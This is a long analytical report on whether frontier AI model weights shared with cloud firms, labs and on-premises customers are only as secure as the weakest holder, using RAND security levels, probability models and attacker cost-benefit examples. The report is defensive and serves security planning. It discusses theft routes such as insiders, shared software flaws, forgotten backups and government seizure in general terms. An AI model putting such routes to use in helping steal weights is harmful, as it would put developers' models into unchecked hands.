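# Whether shared frontier AI weights are only as secure as their weakest authorized holder

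## Model weights, the organizations that hold copies, and the levels used to grade their security

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learned in training. A large language model answers a question by using these numbers in a long series of calculations on the text. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture (the plan that fixes which calculations happen in which order) and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, often keep their weights secret, but they may let cloud companies, government laboratories, and customers who want the model on their own machines hold copies. A common claim is that the weights are then only as secure as the least secure of these organizations. Judging that claim requires knowing what a thief gains from a copy, who holds copies, and what it means for one holder to be more secure than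 another.

### What a thief gains

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND. RAND (2024) singled out the weights because they are the product of everything spent on computing power, training data and improved methods. Anyone who wants to reproduce a model without its weights has to assemble all of these again. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

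A thief who has the weights needs far less, namely the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, which is less than seven dollars per million words of output. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and three words make about four tokens.) This running cost assumes that the thief owns or rents machines with enough memory for a file that may reach terabytes. RAND sees little protection in keeping the architecture secret, because its description is short enough for an engineer to memorize, many employees need to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

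Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original stays where it was. It also cannot reach the file on the thief's machines, so it cannot refuse requests, log use or close accounts there. A thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centers. Further copies cost almost nothing to make. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, whose weights had leaked irretrievably.

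RAND observes that once a model is public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it. RAND was writing about developers who publish their weights on purpose, but the point applies equally when one holder's copy leaks onto the open internet, because the other holders' security then no longer protects the model. If an intelligence service steals a copy and keeps it to itself, the damage is just as permanent, but the remaining holders still have reason to protect their copies from everyone else.

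### Who holds copies

Cloud companies are the most familiar outside holders of weights. Amazon Web Services, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service, from data centers in many parts of the world. A model's weights must be loaded into the memory of machines in each region where it answers requests, so wide availability means many loaded copies, even if one company runs them all.

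Other customers do not want to send their data to a cloud and ask to run the model on machines in their own buildings. RAND calls this on-premises deployment, in which "a separate organization runs the model independently". Google offers its Gemini models in roughly this form through Google Distributed Cloud. Each new customer can mean a new site with its own guards, administrators and habits.

Government laboratories are also on-premises customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced an agreement to work with Microsoft to deploy one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. An OpenAI representative brought the weights of the model o3 in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and with armed security, according to Keating's (2026) Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT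 on a nuclear supercomputer*, which van der Weij quoted at length on the forum LessWrong. Weights that take up terabytes are slow to smuggle out over a network, but they fit on a few drives.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on Venado, by then on a classified network, as a shared resource for the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirms the deployment and lists Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia as the laboratories sharing it. Neither announcement mentions the briefcases, so that detail rests on Keating's reporting. He also writes that researchers first used the system for a wide range of science and that the machine moved to the secure network only in August. If he is right, the protection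 around this copy changed within a few months even though the copy stayed on the same machine.

In this report, "authorized holder" means the developer and any organization that, with the developer's consent, has a copy of the weights or runs the machines on which the model is loaded. Los Alamos is a holder because it has the weights on its own premises. Users are not holders, whether they are Sandia scientists querying o3 on Venado or members of the public using a chatbot, because the weights stay on the server. An organization that runs the machines may have no file it can read if the developer keeps the encryption keys. Confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and releases keys only to approved software, is an attempt to keep the weights unreadable to that organization. The organization still counts as a holder because the processor has to work with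 the weights, and whoever controls the machine is closer to them than any user.

Users can also try to steal a model through its ordinary interface. RAND lists two methods that can work this way, model extraction and model distillation. The attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct parts of the model or to train an imitation. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed that they could not say how well this works against frontier models. Such an attack needs no authorized copy outside the developer, so it bears little on the question of sharing.

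### Attacker classes and security levels

Comparing holders' security requires a scale. RAND built one from interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and from a list of 38 ways to steal weights. The scale sorts attacks into five operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them, and defenses into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attack they should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints both sets of definitions unchanged.

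| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; a log of who had access |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; monitoring of copies across the network |
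| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Software interfaces that make copying the weights hard; an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing |
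| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; strict limits on hardware and software suppliers |

The classes describe operations, not organizations. A capable hacker group's opportunistic attempt on a low-priority target falls under OC2, while a serious effort by the same group may fall under OC3. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The security level a holder needs against a state therefore depends on how badly that state wants the particular model.

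The levels are cumulative, and the higher ones add redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5. The definitions include no guarantees or numerical estimates, and their wording weakens as the levels rise. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations, and an SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

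The threat model includes insiders only from SL3 up. RAND excludes them at SL2, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. This matters for shared weights because each additional holder gives more people legitimate access. The OC3 definition covers insiders "within the organization", and whether that includes a partner's staff is disputed.

Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop, while its checklist, which RAND calls a benchmark, estimates the minimum needed to stop that attacker. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether security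 requires cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and about limiting the rate at which data can leave a system, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. A claim that a holder is at SL4 is therefore less certain than a claim that it is at SL2, even if both come from an honest auditor.

### Changes since 2024, and where developers stand

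In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. It judged that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that some of the necessary equipment did not exist yet. Most later work starts from this gap. In May 2025 Thiergart described an SL5 Task Force of around 40 people from across the industry, which she leads with Philip Reiner and which aims to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. In May 2026 Thiergart, Reiner and four co-authors published a first revision of a standard for that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) keeps RAND's target of defending against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It argues that frontier AI needs data center standards made for its own uses, which preserve as much productivity as possible and which their authors can update.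 Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND report, has also proposed a national effort to reach SL5 (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

The difficulty of serving a model at SL5 affects outside holders more than developers. RAND's benchmark keeps weights on an isolated network "except for production use", meaning when the model is serving people, and RAND called for more research on how to serve a model at SL5 at all. Thiergart listed the same problem as open a year later. A developer can isolate a model that it is not using, but a cloud company or an on-premises customer usually has its copy in order to run it.

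Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme in July 2026 by adding five levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. They renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (W for weights) to distinguish them from the new ones. An organization might sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The researchers also note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. Sharing a copy can therefore expose a little of the developer's research, both to the recipient and to anyone who steals the copy.

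Little public information exists about which level leading developers have reached. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody states the levels publicly. She also mentioned that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their laptops. The SL2 benchmark allows weights on servers only, so a company where this happened had not finished SL2. Her estimate is now a year and a half old and may well be too low. Developers do publish grades of their own, such as the ASL-3 Security Standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025, but these are not RAND levels. Thiergart's estimate also doesn't cover the cloud companies, customers and laboratories that hold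 the same weights.

### The weakest-holder claim

The weakest-holder claim says that shared weights are only as secure as the least secure authorized holder. RAND comes near it in a remark about surplus copies: even if a system's security is otherwise comprehensive, a thief can still take the weights wherever a less secure copy exists. But "only as secure as" can mean two things. In its weak form the claim is that the security of the weights is *at most* that of the weakest holder. In its strong form it is that the two are *equal*. Suppose that p_i is the compromise probability of holder i, the chance that a thief gets a usable copy from that holder in a given period, and that P is the chance that a thief gets one from any holder at all. Then the two forms are:

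- Weak form: P ≥ max p_i
- Strong form: P = max p_i

The weak form is hard to deny as long as every copy is usable, because stealing the weakest holder's copy is enough to steal the model. RAND's remark supports only this form. The strong form also requires that the other holders add nothing to the risk. If a developer and a cloud company are both at SL4 and an on-premises customer is at SL2, the weak form implies that the weights have at most SL2 protection, and the strong form implies that they have exactly SL2 protection. Someone who believes the strong form should spend the whole security budget on the customer until it catches up. They also have no reason to object to more holders at SL4, however many, whereas someone who accepts only the weak form may have reason to object.

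## How the risk of theft combines across several holders

The risk that other holders add to the weakest holder's depends on whether thieves breach them on the same occasions as the weakest or on different ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every copy is complete and usable, so one theft is enough, and we consider the risk over one year.

### Two limiting cases

Consider holders that have nothing to do with one another. Holder i keeps its copy safe for the year with probability 1 − p_i. If events at one holder have no bearing on events at the rest, the chance that all n copies stay safe is the product of these probabilities, and P is the remainder:

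P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_n)

Security analysts already use this formula within single organizations. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, apply it to the software flaws on one computer to find the chance that an attacker exploits at least one within 30 days. Under the same formula, each additional holder of the weights raises P unless that holder's security is perfect.

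Now suppose instead that a single attacker, whose strength is not known in advance, tries each year. Write S for the attacker's strength and t_i for the strength needed to break holder i. The attacker breaks every holder whose t_i is below S, and no others, so p_i is the probability that S exceeds t_i. The weakest holder has the lowest t_i and therefore the largest p_i. Any attacker who can break at least one holder can break the weakest, so P equals the largest p_i and the strong form of the claim is exact. The same result holds for several attackers in a year if S is the strength of the strongest.

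More generally, the strong form is exact only if thieves never steal the weights from another holder in a year when the weakest holder stays safe. This condition is hard to meet, because a single dishonest administrator at the best-defended holder could steal the weights there with access that would be of no use at the weakest holder.

The nested model fits RAND's scale of attackers rather well, though it describes outside hackers better than insiders. RAND defines each of its five classes to include the capacities of all the classes below it, so an operation that can beat an SL4 holder should also be able to beat an SL2 holder. But RAND presents the scale as a simplification of several things that vary separately, including funding, expertise and existing access to the organization. It puts insiders and crime syndicates together in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same,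 although the necessary measures only partly overlap.

The strong form closely resembles a model from the economics of security. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the largest effort, or on the smallest, and calls the last kind "weakest link". His example is a city wall of uneven height, where the city is only as safe as the wall's lowest point. If all the defenders are alike, reliability in this model does not change with their number, which is also what the strong form implies for holders of weights. If they differ, a larger group is less reliable because it is more likely to include someone who finds effort unusually burdensome. So even someone who accepts the strong form has reason to be careful about adding holders whose security they cannot check.

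A single wall may be a poor comparison for shared weights, because each holder keeps its own copy behind its own defenses. The holder with the weakest defenses is the easiest to break into, but an insider at any holder could help thieves take the weights.

### The general bounds

Whatever the connection between holders, P cannot leave a certain range:

largest p_i ≤ P ≤ p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_n

The lower bound is the weak form of the claim. For the upper bound, note that adding up the p_i counts a year twice if thieves rob two holders in it, so the sum can be too large but never too small. P reaches the sum only when no two holders ever lose copies in the same year. (If the sum is above 1, the upper bound is simply 1.)

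Where P falls in this range depends on how thefts at different holders are correlated. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), a study of insurance against cloud outages, relies on earlier work by Böhme and Kataria, who found that cyber incidents at different firms are either positively correlated or uncorrelated. Negative correlation is rare. Suppose the same is true of weights, so that learning that some holders stayed safe never makes it less likely that the next one did. P then lies between the nested value and the independent value, and the independent value is the more pessimistic of the two.

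This may not carry over completely, because a criminal who extorts money from one firm can go on to extort the next, whereas a thief who has the weights gains little from a second copy. If thieves stop after their first success, thefts at different holders tend to exclude one another, and P rises above its value under independence towards the sum of the p_i. The increase is small when the p_i are small, because the two values are then close.

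### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real company. Five organizations hold the weights, and their yearly chances of being compromised are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 10 percent. The table compares this group with the same group without its weakest holder, the same group after that holder improves its security, and a group of twenty holders that all have good security.

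| Yearly chance of theft at each holder | P if nested | P if independent | Upper bound (the sum) | P over three years if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 and 10% | 10% | 15.3% | 16% | 39.2% |
| Weakest removed: 1, 1, 2 and 2% | 2% | 5.9% | 6% | 16.6% |
| Weakest improved: 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2% | 2% | 7.8% | 8% | 21.5% |
| Twenty holders at 1% | 1% | 18.2% | 20% | 45.3% |

For the original group, the strong form gives a 10 percent risk of theft and independence gives 15.3 percent. Removing the weakest holder is the best single step available in either case. It lowers the risk slightly more under independence (9.4 percentage points) than under nesting (8 points), because in the nested model some of the attackers who would have robbed the weakest holder can also rob the two holders at 2 percent, and removing the weakest does not stop them.

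The two models differ more on whether to remove the weakest holder or improve its security. If thefts are nested, cutting that holder's risk to 2 percent lowers P as much as removing its copy. If thefts are independent, the improved holder still adds almost two percentage points to P, because its copy is one more that could be stolen.

The twenty holders are the hardest case for the strong form. Each is as secure as the best holder in the original group. Yet if they are independent, the chance that somebody steals the model in a given year is 18.2 percent, which is higher than in the group with the bad holder. Even eleven independent holders at 1 percent are slightly riskier than one holder at 10 percent. A developer who checks only that each new partner meets a standard would not notice the increase in combined risk, because each one passes.

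The same problem appears when security levels are defined by a probability. RAND does not define them this way, but *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, takes a level to mean a 95 percent chance of resisting an attacker of the corresponding class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. Suppose that two holders each just meet this standard and each face one such attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that both holders resist is 90.25 percent, and the chance that five holders all resist is 77.4 percent, so the group falls below the level that each member meets. Dean's definition is only one reasonable choice, and several of the supplement's forecasts rest partly on anonymous polls of security professionals. But any definition that allows some chance of failure has the same consequence, at least when the failures are independent.

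### Risk over several years

Developers share weights for longer than a year. If the chance of at least one theft is P each year, independent of other years, the chance over T years is 1 − (1 − P)^T. For the original five holders, the three-year chance is 39.2 percent if thefts from different holders are independent, and 27.1 percent if thefts are nested and a new attacker of uncertain strength appears each year.

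Multiplying the yearly probability by three would overstate the risk, and over a long enough period the same method would give a probability above 1. Shaffer and Voicu avoid this by converting each probability into a hazard, the rate at which the event occurs, with the formula h = −ln(1 − p)/t. If the events are independent, hazards add across both holders and years. In the example, the weakest holder has a hazard of 0.105 a year and the whole group has 0.166. The weakest holder therefore accounts for about 64 percent of the group's hazard, and looking only at that holder leaves out the other 36 percent.

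A constant hazard is an assumption. Shaffer and Voicu fitted a curve to the dates on which 1,362 software flaws entered a US government catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. They found that the hazard falls as a flaw ages, partly because attackers move on to newer targets. Thieves may likewise lose interest in a model when better ones appear. The hazard may also rise for a while as attackers learn how a holder's systems work.

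The meaning of the 10 percent matters more, because it affects how the risk grows over time. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. Randomness is not knowing which face of a die will come up, and ignorance is not knowing what is printed on the faces. If the weakest holder's 10 percent is randomness, each year is a new roll, and the chance of a theft from that holder within three years is 27.1 percent. Suppose instead that it is ignorance, with a 10 percent chance that some attacker can already break this holder's security and will do so within the year, and a 90 percent chance that no attacker will be able to for the whole three years. Then the risk after three years is still 10 percent. Real estimates mix the two, so the three-year column in the table is probably too high if much of the uncertainty is about what attackers can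 do.

Attackers also get more attempts over time. RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation is to succeed with each method of attack, and warned that the chance of at least one success is higher if many such attempts are likely. Twenty independent attempts on one holder, each with a 1 percent chance of success, have an 18.2 percent chance of at least one success, the same as one attempt on each of twenty holders. A holder that defeats 999 out of 1,000 attempts still has a 9.5 percent chance of losing its copy if it faces 100 attempts a year. Attempts against one unchanged defense are not really independent, because whatever stopped one team may also stop the next. But p_i covers the whole year, so it depends on how often attackers try as well as on how good the defenses are.

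### What makes holders fail together

Many real holders run the same operating systems, rent the same processors and buy from the same suppliers, so holders are not independent, though they are not perfectly nested either. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) points out that a working attack on a widely used component simultaneously affects every organization that uses that component.

RAND's catalog of past attacks contains several cases that show how this could happen to holders of weights:

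- **AI software.** Many leading AI companies use a framework called Ray. Vulnerabilities in it allowed attackers to compromise models and gain access to sensitive data.
- **Hardware.** A flaw in graphics processors, disclosed in January 2024 under the name LeftoverLocals, let one program read another's leftover data from the processor's memory. Those data might include model weights.
- **Identity systems.** In the SolarWinds breach, the attackers managed to forge login tokens for Microsoft's cloud, which compromised the cloud resources of the affected organizations.
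- **Contractors.** The thieves who took customer data from the retailer Target came in through the company that serviced its heating and air conditioning. A contractor who works for two holders is a way into both.

The costs of attacking have a similar effect. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software is expensive, but RAND expects states and other large organizations to pay for it because they can then use the flaw in many operations at little extra cost. Each use risks revealing the flaw to defenders, however, so an attacker who could steal from ten holders may choose to steal from only one.

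Shaffer and Voicu give an example from their own field of how much shared parts can matter for P. If fifteen flaws in the same piece of web software each have a 2 percent chance of exploitation, and one treats them as independent, the chance that at least one is exploited is 26 percent. But if either all of the flaws are exploited or none are, the chance is about 2 percent, and the independent formula overstates the risk by a factor of 13.

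The same is true of the twenty holders. Suppose that half of each holder's 1 percent risk comes from a cloud system that all twenty share and that fails for all of them together, while the other half is independent. P falls from 18.2 percent to 10 percent. If all the risk comes from the shared system, P is 1 percent and the strong form is exact again. So for given p_i, sharing more of the risk lowers P. This benefits the developer, because the first leak does most of the harm. An insurer would prefer independent risks, because twenty simultaneous claims cost twenty times as much as one.

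The qualifier "for given p_i" matters because a shared part can also change the p_i. Suppose the twenty holders, each with an independent risk of 1 percent, all install a new tool. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that a flaw in the tool exposes all of them. Each p_i roughly triples, to about 3 percent, but P rises only from 18.2 to 19.8 percent. If the developer were the only holder, P would rise from 1 percent to about 3.

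A common platform may, however, be safer than anything its users would have built. RAND advises organizations with modest security budgets to rely on existing products, because their own designs are more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to fix old ones. A good shared platform lowers the p_i and makes the remaining failures coincide, and both effects reduce P. Determining whether a particular platform is good enough for this requires examining the platform itself, since the formulas don't assess its quality.

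Requiring holders to use different software would help somewhat, but it would not make their risks of theft independent. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reviews systems that run several separately developed versions of a program so that one might work when another fails. The evidence is clear that this improves reliability, but the versions do not fail independently, and the degree of dependence is hard to assess. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the possibility that if the same few AI systems write most software, programs from unrelated organizations will come to share the same weaknesses. It adds that simply telling the AI to vary its work might be enough to prevent this.

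Bribing a technician at one company or breaking into one data center does not help a thief reach the copy at another. Because these routes are separate, real holders do not fully fit the nested case, however much software they share.

### Several sites, and copies nobody counted

So far this section has treated each holder as one place. A cloud company that runs a model in ten regions is something between one holder and ten. Its regions share software, login systems and senior administrators, but each has its own guards, local technicians and equipment.

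It is easy enough to put this into the formula. Let c be the yearly chance of a failure that exposes all the company's sites, and s the chance of a theft that is purely local to one site. With m sites, the company's compromise probability is

p = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − s)^m

If c is 1 percent and s is 0.2 percent, again only for illustration, a company has a p of 1.2 percent with one site and 3 percent with ten. Treating the ten sites as one would miss more than half of the risk. Treating them as ten independent holders at 1.2 percent each would give 11.4 percent, which is far too high. The right count depends on how much of the risk is local, and may be quite close to ten for a company with strong central systems and careless local staff.

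Sites are easy to list, but the less secure extra copies that RAND warns about are harder to list, because the security team often does not know they exist. People make some of these copies on purpose, such as backups or a research group's working copies, but do not protect them properly. Others are left behind by accident, such as checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model saved during training) or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete.

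RAND's examples come from outside AI but are easy to apply to it. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers took Uber user data from database backups in a less secure environment. An unencrypted USB stick that a Heathrow Airport employee dropped in the street in 2017 held the airport's patrol schedules and camera locations. Frontier weights may be too big for a USB stick, but they fit easily on a backup server.

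A forgotten copy raises the p_i of the organization that has it, perhaps by a lot, without changing that organization's main defenses or official level. The weakest copy therefore may not belong to the weakest holder. A holder with otherwise excellent security but one neglected backup can be a greater risk than a mediocre holder who keeps a single copy and knows where it is.

RAND generalizes the point to all routes of attack. Distinct kinds of attack "can often act as independent paths toward reaching the weights", and spending more on defense against malicious code does not make up for a gap in physical security or staff vetting. "Independent" here means that a thief needs only one of the paths, not that the paths are statistically independent, on which RAND gives no evidence. Each p_i therefore has the same structure as P. It is at least the chance of success along the holder's most exposed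 path and at most the sum of the chances along all its paths. A new holder adds a set of paths, some through the same software that everyone else uses and some through its own staff and buildings.

### Why nobody can measure the probabilities

This arithmetic needs values for the p_i, and no good estimates exist. Thefts of frontier weights are too few to yield a rate for any type of holder, let alone for a particular holder. Data on cyberattacks in general cannot fill the gap. Lohn notes that intrusions are common enough for statistics, but that predicting them still involves much ignorance about attackers' motives and new methods. Both matter a great deal when the attacker is a state and the target is something it has never tried to steal.

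Successful thefts also tend to stay hidden. According to RAND, most advanced attackers persist for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate of the risk of theft based on detected attacks would therefore be too low, and the error would be greatest for the attackers who worry developers most.

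A holder's own records have a similar bias. Shaffer and Voicu describe a defense that catches 70 percent of attacks and does not detect the rest. Since the missed attacks never enter its logs, an analyst who relies on the logs will conclude that it stops nearly everything. Hiring people to attack the system gives better evidence, because the testers know how many attacks they made. Automated tests only try techniques that somebody has already described. Human testers can try new ones, but they have limited time and cover only part of the system.

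The remaining option is expert judgment, and RAND collected a good deal of it, but nobody can convert its feasibility scores into the p_i of a cloud company at SL3. The scores are ratings from 1 to 5, not probabilities. They assume a victim with only SL1 security, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps are needed.

Stating a range would be more honest. If each figure in the five-holder example could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the weakest holder's p_i is between 3.3 and 30 percent, and P is between 3.3 and 48 percent under the general bounds. A range that wide is of little use for deciding whether the arrangement is safe enough.

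Some conclusions do not need the numbers, however. P is never below the largest p_i, so work on the other holders cannot make up for a bad one. Removing a copy cannot raise P if the remaining p_i stay the same, though they may not if attackers then turn to another holder. The strong form can understate P by at most the sum of the other holders' p_i, so even rough information can be enough to judge it. If one holder's p_i is plainly much larger than that sum, the strong form is nearly right whether or not the holders fail together, and the developer can concentrate on that holder without settling the question of dependence.

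When many holders have similar security, P depends mostly on how closely their risks are linked. If each of twenty holders has a 1 percent risk of theft, P can be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent, and a more precise estimate of the 1 percent would hardly narrow that range. The developer would learn more by finding out which holders use the same login system and whose technicians can reach the machines.

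## Which holder an attacker chooses, and what each holder spends on defence

The probability that a holder is compromised depends on which holder attackers target and how much each holder spends on defence.

### The attacker's calculation

A thief who is after money needs the average gain from an attack to exceed its cost, as Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash. If the thief also risks punishment, the expected gain from one attempt on one holder is

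expected gain = qV − C − dF

Here q is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the value of a copy to the attacker, C is the cost of the attempt, d is the chance of getting caught, and F is the penalty. An attacker picks the holder with the highest expected gain, and attacks none if the expected gain is negative for all of them.

Suppose a cloud company and a much smaller customer hold identical copies of the weights. The cloud company has far better defenses, but one of its engineers secretly works for a rival of the developer. The customer has ordinary office security and no spies. The table gives made-up figures, in millions of dollars, for a criminal group and the rival.

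| Attacker and target | Chance of success (q) | Value of a copy (V) | Cost (C) | Expected penalty (dF) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals, cloud company | 2% | 20 | 1 | 20% × 5 = 1 | −1.6 |
| Criminals, customer | 20% | 20 | 0.5 | 10% × 5 = 0.5 | 3 |
| Rival, cloud company | 40% | 100 | 1 | 10% × 50 = 5 | 34 |
| Rival, customer | 20% | 100 | 0.5 | 10% × 50 = 5 | 14.5 |

The criminals rob the customer, and would not try the cloud company even if the customer had no copy. The rival would profit from robbing either, but it expects more than twice as much profit from the cloud company, where its engineer can reach the weights. The weakest holder therefore depends on the attacker, and is the customer for the criminals and the cloud company for the rival. An audit of firewalls and door locks would rank the cloud company as more secure, and that ranking would be correct for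 outsiders.

This is a problem for the strong form of the weakest-holder claim, which is exactly true when every attacker who can steal from any holder can steal from the same weakest one. If the criminals and the rival each make their preferred attempt once a year, with independent outcomes, the chance of at least one theft that year is 52 percent, although neither holder alone has more than a 40 percent chance of being robbed.

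What the developer should fix also depends on who the attacker is. If better defenses at the customer cut the criminals' chance of success to 4 percent, their expected gain falls to −$0.2 million and they give up. The rival carries on as before. If the cloud company instead finds and dismisses the engineer, the rival turns to the customer and still has a 20 percent chance of success.

### Knowledge, access and deterrence

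Attackers can choose only among the holders they know about. OpenAI and Los Alamos both announced that o3 was running on Venado, and cloud companies advertise which models they sell, but a private firm that runs a model in its own building doesn't have to tell anyone. Keeping the developer's customer list confidential probably reduces the number of attempts on such firms, but it doesn't help against an attacker whose source inside the developer can read the list.

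Existing access can result from years of preparation. RAND describes states that train people before they apply for sensitive jobs. Many organizations select on similar criteria, so a candidate trained for one holder needs little adjustment to suit another. An attacker can also recruit someone who already works there, and can reduce the risk by lying about who is asking and why. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to a scheme that supposedly slows it down. An investor can push a holder into a collaboration that gives a third party legitimate access. Executives may also approve the access themselves for payment, though it is disputed whether a security level should cover a cloud partner's executives. Each of these routes raises q at one holder without changing it at the others.

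The cost of an attack also depends on the attacker. States can reuse their tools, so RAND warns against judging a defense by the market price of breaking it, such as $500,000 for a way into the Chrome browser.

Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught (d) and the penalty (F). In the example, the criminals would stop robbing the customer if the penalty rose from $5 million to $35 million, or if their chance of getting caught rose from 10 to 70 percent. Neither change is easy to arrange, and a foreign intelligence service has little to fear from a court. It may fear retaliation, which RAND expects to be significant if a state seizes a facility by force. Breaking into a building is usually riskier than hacking, but RAND notes that capable adversaries can anonymously hire local criminals. The penalty may also differ between holders with equally good security. A state would probably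 face a stronger response for robbing a nuclear weapons laboratory than for robbing a software company, which gives it a reason to prefer the software company.

### Governments that can demand a copy

A government can order a company on its territory to hand over the weights, or seize the machines. In the formula, q is then close to 1, C is small, and dF is nearly zero because the attacker controls the police. The holder's protection against hackers makes no difference here, so a data center that is secure against most foreign intelligence services may still be the easiest place for its host government to obtain the model.

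RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign country that steals in secret, so its security levels do not measure a holder's exposure to its own government. RAND adds that organizations will find weights significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for domestic operations. Its catalog of attacks ranges from legal surveillance to armed force, and both have occurred in cases that did not involve AI weights. Around 2000, the FBI monitored internet use with Carnivore, a tool it could use with a court's authorization. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

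A developer loses control of a copy of the weights if a government lawfully orders a holder to hand it over, just as it would if the copy were stolen. The government becomes a new holder that the developer did not choose and cannot inspect. If a cloud company runs a model in ten countries, each of the ten governments can order access to at least the site in its own territory. What a government gets there depends partly on whether the holder can decrypt the weights. Keeping every copy in the developer's home country reduces the number of governments with this power to one.

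### Attackers who move on

Fixing one weakness often sends attackers to another. Fraud in shops fell after Britain's banks introduced chip cards with PINs to stop it. But fraudsters began to use cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without the physical card rose far more than the banks had forecast.

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models repeated attack and defence, using the example of a defender who faces 25 possible threats and can buy a defence against each. In every round, the attacker carries out the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, while the defender has only a rough idea. The asset is worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

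A moderately uncertain defender with only one chance to invest does best to buy 12 defenses. If it can invest again later, it should start with nine and add others as attacks reveal which ones it needs. Attacks then succeed in 6.1 percent of rounds instead of 2.4 percent, but the return on security spending rises from 31.2 to 52.8 percent. Böhme and Moore conclude that a firm that leaves some weaknesses open may be acting rationally.

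The advice to wait for the first attack does not suit a developer. In Böhme and Moore's model, an attack costs the defender one fortieth of the asset's value, so the defender can afford to learn from several. Waiting could be disastrous for a developer because the first theft of weights may destroy most of the value of keeping them secret, so the developer has to learn from failed attempts and from testers it hires. A partner that loses little when someone else's weights leak is closer to the defender in the model, and waiting could be sensible for it. Böhme and Moore note that their model leaves out the costs that one firm's insecurity imposes on the public.

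Some evidence from real attacks suggests that attackers look for easier targets. In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra studied more than 400 million security alerts from over 900 firms in 2006 and 2007. When a software flaw was made public immediately, attackers tried it on slightly more firms but made about 3.6 percent fewer attempts in total. Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that attackers probe widely and give up wherever they find countermeasures. The effect is small, and other explanations are possible. Giving up after a quick probe also makes much more sense for an attacker with hundreds of alternatives than for one who wants a particular model and can get it from only five places.

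### Who sets the level of effort

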